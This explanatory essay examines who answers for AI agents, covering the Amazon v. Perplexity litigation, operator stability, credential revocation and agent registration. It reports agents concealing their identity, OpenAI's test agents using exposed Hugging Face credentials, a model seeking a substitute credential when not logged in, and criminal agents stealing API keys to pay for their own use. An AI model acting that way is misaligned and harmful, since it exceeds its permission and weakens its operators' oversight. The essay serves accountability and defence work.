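Even when the studio's owner has approved the exact amount of a payment, her agent also needs the payment company's permission to make it. The money is hers, but the company owns the payment system and can set terms for using it. If those terms exclude software agents, the agent lacks permission despite the owner's approval. Claim 5, that someone entitled to permit the request stands behind it and answers for it, can fail for that reason alone.

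With OAuth, the two permissions normally arrive together, because the company's authorization server has to accept the agent's program as a client before asking the owner for her consent. An agent that works in her logged-in browser has only her permission, because the company that runs the website agreed to serve her when she opened her account, but nobody has asked the company about the agent.

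### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon alleged that Perplexity committed computer fraud by not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person.

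Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, an opinion for the federal appeals court known as the Ninth Circuit, describes how the software works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

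Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If the user has logged in, Amazon receives requests from a customer's computer with that customer's valid session.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The ban was hard to enforce because Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in the user-agent string, a line of text with which a browser describes itself to a website. Amazon could have blocked the agent if the string had identified it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the Assistant.

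Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1984, and on a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what they were authorized to access. A company can sue if the access costs it at least $5,000 in a year.

Perplexity's main defence was that it had never entered an Amazon computer, because Amazon's data went first to the user's machine and then, as screenshots, to Perplexity. The company compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without Apple visiting the shop. Perplexity also argued that any intention was the user's, because software has none beyond what the user tells it to do.

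Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously. Perplexity had said that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. Amazon argued that the access was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed that behaviour.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures, and the rulings on Comet

Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. One of its promotions triggered messages to its users' Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The court held Power liable for what it did after the letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough.

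Under that decision, a user's permission does not override a service's express refusal. District Judge Maxine Chesney took a similar view of Comet in March 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the agent out of the store until the court decided the case. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

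On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel set the injunction aside. Smith reasons that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. On the facts before the court, the user used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those acts alone did not amount to entry. The California claim failed for the same reason.

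The panel was also cautious because the federal law is mainly a criminal one, and courts resolve ambiguities in such laws against liability. Another reason was that if the Assistant's shopping counted as hacking by Perplexity, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of aiding a crime.

The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically right. In a law blog commentary, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

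The panel found no access by Perplexity, so it had no need to decide whether Perplexity was authorized, and it did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and its rule about authorization still stands. The outcome may therefore depend on where an agent runs. If a company ran the same shopping agent on its own servers, and those servers contacted Amazon, the company could not use the argument that succeeded for Perplexity, even though the customer would want the same purchase and would have given the same permission.

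Smith also leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on different facts or under other areas of law, and notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

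Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on how the software communicates with Amazon.

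Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims, and no court has yet finally decided whether a shopping agent needs the shop's permission.

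### Refusing an agent through the customer's contract

Amazon has also used its terms of service against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. In the Perplexity case, Amazon accuses the agent's maker, but the wording of this notice implies a breach of the customer's own agreement, which she may never have realized covers agents.

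According to Constantin, Amazon's more specific complaints are that Meta never said Muse would use the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords and uses them from secure storage, much like a credential broker. If that is true, it answers the concern about passwords but not the complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself.

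Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, because a shop has to handle the returns and complaints that an agent's mistakes cause. But Amazon also sells its own agentic products and has advertising to protect. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says that Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements. A service that is free to refuse any agent can use that freedom against competitors. A refusal is easier to defend when the service objects to something an agent does, such as concealing its identity, than when the service admits only its own agents.

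### What makes an operator stable

The appeals court treated the user as the person who accesses Amazon, but she controls only part of the agent. She can close the browser but can't inspect or correct the instructions that Perplexity's servers send. If a faulty update made the Assistant order the wrong goods for ten thousand customers, Perplexity could presumably stop it for all of them, while each customer could stop only her own copy.

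For claim 5 to be true, an agent needs a stable operator, meaning an identifiable person or organisation that knows the agent is running, can revoke its access and answers for what it does. The operator is stable if all of this remains true when an employee leaves, the agent moves to another machine or somebody copies it. A company can be a stable operator only if somebody there has the job of watching the agent and the power to stop it.

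| Case | Does the operator know what is running? | Can it revoke the agent's access? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent whose creator has left | No | Yes, but it has no reason to look | The company, though nobody there has the job |
| A thousand copies with one key | It knows the agent but perhaps not every copy | Only for all the copies at once | The company that runs them |
| An agent that starts others | Only if the first agent keeps a record | Only where it can find the credentials | The first agent's operator, unless another party takes over |

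When the freelancer responsible for the monthly Calder payments left, the studio closed his email account and login, but his agent's key kept working. The owner could delete the key in a minute, but she doesn't know that anything is using it.

A register of agents would help if it assigned each one to a role, such as "bookkeeper", so that responsibility passed to the next person in the job. The studio could also let a key lapse unless somebody confirms every three months that its agent is still needed. A forgotten agent may be doing something important, such as paying the insurance, so the studio should send a warning before the key stops working.

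Suppose a software company runs a copy of its invoice agent for each of a thousand customers, and every copy uses the same key at a document store. Copy 417 starts deleting files. The store knows from the key which company to call, but it can't tell the copies apart, so it must either cut off all thousand customers or let the deletions continue. The company can stop copy 417 on its own machines if its logs show which copy made each request. The company is stable enough to answer for the agent, but the key covers too many copies. Workload identity could give each copy its own credential.

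When an agent starts other agents, the operator is less certain who permitted a request. Suppose the studio's agent starts twenty research agents, and one of these rents a server, starts another agent there and gives it an API key. When the owner stops the first agent, the agent on the rented server keeps running. Delegation tokens can record who passed authority to whom, but an agent that hands over only a key leaves no such record.

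A sensible default is for the operator of the first agent to answer for every agent that agent starts, unless another party has agreed to take one over. The operator chose the tools that let the agent start others and was best placed to limit them. Without this rule, an operator could avoid responsibility by having its agent start another one. The operator also needs technical limits, such as a ban on creating credentials that outlive the agent's own, because it can't revoke a key it doesn't know exists.

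### What an agent identifier can refer to

An agent's identifier can refer to a model, a deployment or a running instance. A deployment is one operator's combination of a model with instructions, tools and credentials. A running instance is a single process, from the moment it starts until it stops.

| Identifier | Example | What a service would stop by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name and version of a language model | Every operator's agents that use the model, if the service could verify which model an agent uses |
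| Deployment | "studio-agent" | All the copies of that agent that the studio runs |
| Running instance | The copy of "studio-agent" that started at 09:02 | One process, which might return under a new identifier after a restart |

A model's name helps in investigating a fault that affects many operators, but it doesn't identify anyone who can answer for a payment. A deployment identifier can lead to the operator. An instance identifier can show which copy sent a request, if the operator keeps records that link the two.

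API keys often correspond to none of these. In the example of the invoice agent, the relation runs in both directions:

```text
key A       → copies 1 to 1,000 of the invoice agent
copy 417    → key A
              a token for the mail service
              a logged-in browser session
```

If the document store revokes key A, it also cuts off the 999 copies that were behaving properly, and copy 417 can still read mail and use the browser.

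Revoking a credential doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes attackers who broke into companies' cloud systems and created accounts for themselves, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. Those accounts would keep working after a company replaced the stolen credential.

Revocation may also take time. A service that looks up each API key can refuse a deleted key immediately, but a service that verifies signed OAuth tokens without checking with the issuer may accept a revoked token until it expires.

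An operator who wants to stop one agent completely has to do several things, preferably in this order:

1. Stop the running process and anything that would restart it.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, including those that nobody meant it to use.
3. End its browser sessions.
4. Find any accounts, keys or other agents it created, and repeat the procedure for each.

If the operator revokes a credential before stopping the agent, the agent may look for a substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 did this when it found that it wasn't logged in to GitHub. A service can't follow the whole procedure on its own, because it controls only the credentials it accepts and can't stop a process on somebody else's computer.

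### Stolen keys that paid for the theft of more keys

A thief's agents may have an operator who knows exactly what they are doing and can stop them at any time, but the stolen credential leads investigators to someone else. In November 2026, Amazon described a campaign in which attackers' agents used stolen API keys to pay for the models that ran them. The agents used Artex, an open-source tool meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses.

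According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the campaign formed a loop:

1. The agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications.
2. They extracted API keys for language models from those applications.
3. They tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool.
4. The pool paid for more model requests, which the agents used to look for more applications.

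Many of the targets were gateways, which hold an organisation's keys for several model providers, so one break-in could supply keys to many accounts. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer businesses to personal projects, and grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

Much of Amazon's evidence came from requests the agents sent to decoy systems, which Amazon had made to look like popular AI services. The requests contained records of the agents' instructions and progress. These records can show what the operators asked for, but an agent may report a success that didn't happen. Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target on the list. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that Amazon couldn't independently verify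 every outcome.

The campaign's length is uncertain too. Cybernews reports that it began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the decoys captured records between those dates, so the attacks may have started earlier or continued afterwards. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several groups connected with China, based partly on the language of the prompts, the time-zone settings and the choice of targets, some of which another group could imitate.

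A model provider that traced these requests by their keys would have found the victims. Revoking one key would have shut out one victim's account while the agents kept using the other keys.

Resale adds another party between the credential and the person who uses it. Help Net Security reports Google's findings on services that buy or collect stolen access and resell it. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A thief who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. The calls cost the victim nearly a million dollars, or about $2,000 for each minute the keys kept working.

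Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. But the service could return with other keys, and revoking keys didn't identify the customers who had been sending the requests.

Limits on a key can reduce the damage before anyone finds the operator. Columbus Post describes a related case, reported by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, in which attackers obtained a token that worked from any network address and had no rate limit. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, although Cloudflare didn't confirm that any had succeeded. A limit of ten such requests an hour would have stopped most of them, whoever was responsible.

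### Nine days to identify the operator at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

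The identification therefore came nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The circumstances were fairly favourable, because the operator was a large company that could examine its own systems. Tracing a valid credential would have led Hugging Face to one of its users, who had no part in the test. OpenAI knew it was running agents and could stop them, but it took nine days to connect them with the attack. Operators need to know what their agents are doing, not only that they are running.

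A label naming OpenAI could have shortened the search, but a request made with a found credential normally identifies only that credential's owner. To identify the agent's operator as well, a service would have to require a second credential. It would also have to distinguish agents from people, because otherwise an agent could omit the second credential and pass for a human user.

### NIST's work on agent identity

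In February 2026, the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began asking how organisations should identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The paper proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access management methods for agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

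NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and authorize agents, audit what they do and limit prompt injection. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence good enough that a party can't later deny having made a request. Non-repudiation is directly relevant to claim 5, but signatures alone may not provide it. The studio could admit that its agent signed the payment to Calder but deny that anyone there had permitted it.

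The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference programme entry about a planned demonstration project. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on further material as it appears. NIST's work has so far produced questions and a plan, and it doesn't require anyone to register an agent.

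The project concentrates on agents inside businesses. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project aims to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology. The guide should help with forgotten agents and shared keys, since a business can compare its agents with its staff list and issue a separate credential to each copy of an agent. It would help less with Muse at Amazon, where the user, the agent's maker and the shop have no common administrator.

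In the public comment *Re*, astral100 (2026) asks NIST to include decentralised identifiers and agents on open networks. Such identifiers would let an agent prove that it is the same one a service dealt with before, but the service would still need separate evidence of who is responsible for the agent.

### Registering operators

Suppose a registrar checked who an operator was and signed a statement for its agent to present with each request. With made-up field names, the statement might contain:

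```json
{"operator": "Studio Ltd",
 "deployment": "studio-agent",
 "instance": "7f3a-0902",
 "report_misuse_to": "agents@studio.example",
 "exp": 1791385200}
```

The agent would sign its requests with a key tied to the statement. If the instance misbehaved, the service could block it alone and contact the studio, instead of having to choose between stopping a thousand copies and stopping none. If nobody replied, the service could block the whole deployment. The A-corp proposal in *How to Count AIs* would go further by placing a legal entity behind each agent.

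Privacy is a serious objection to any such system. Many people will run their own agents, so the operator's name will be the user's name. If the studio's owner sends her agent to a pharmacy, a job site and a newspaper, and it presents the same statement at each, the three could combine their records of her. Today she can read most public websites without identifying herself.

The registrar could reduce this problem by giving each site a different code for her and linking a code to her name only after a court order or well-documented misuse. The sites could no longer compare her codes, but the registrar would hold a list of who runs which agents. Thieves and governments would have reasons to want that list, and a breach could expose everyone on it, as the OpenCode breach exposed keys from many teams. It would therefore be better to require registration only where an agent can do real harm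 to others, such as making payments or changing accounts, and to let agents read public pages without it.

Some operators won't register at all. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes a hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen keys, choose a budget and supply a list of targets. The same article reports growing interest on criminal forums in open-weight models, which anyone can download. When someone runs such a model on a rented server, no model provider can check the requests, keep logs or ban the account.

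Registering tool developers wouldn't reach these operators either. Artex's original developer made its code repository unavailable on 8 October, after reports of abuse. The Vanguard USA reports that copies and a commercial version continued to spread, and that researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels by early November. The developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes, but even if he was responsible, he couldn't stop the operators' copies or revoke the keys they had stolen.

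A service can refuse requests from unregistered agents, but a criminal using a registered operator's stolen credentials may look like that operator, and one using a stolen browser session may look like an ordinary customer. Registration would therefore be most useful with well-intentioned operators, because it would give services someone to contact when an agent causes a problem.

Services could encourage those operators to register by allowing their agents larger payments or faster access, while setting low limits for agents whose operators haven't registered. This would work only if registering didn't also make an agent easier to exclude for commercial reasons. Perplexity had a reason to conceal its agent, because Amazon could have blocked the agent if its user-agent string had identified it.
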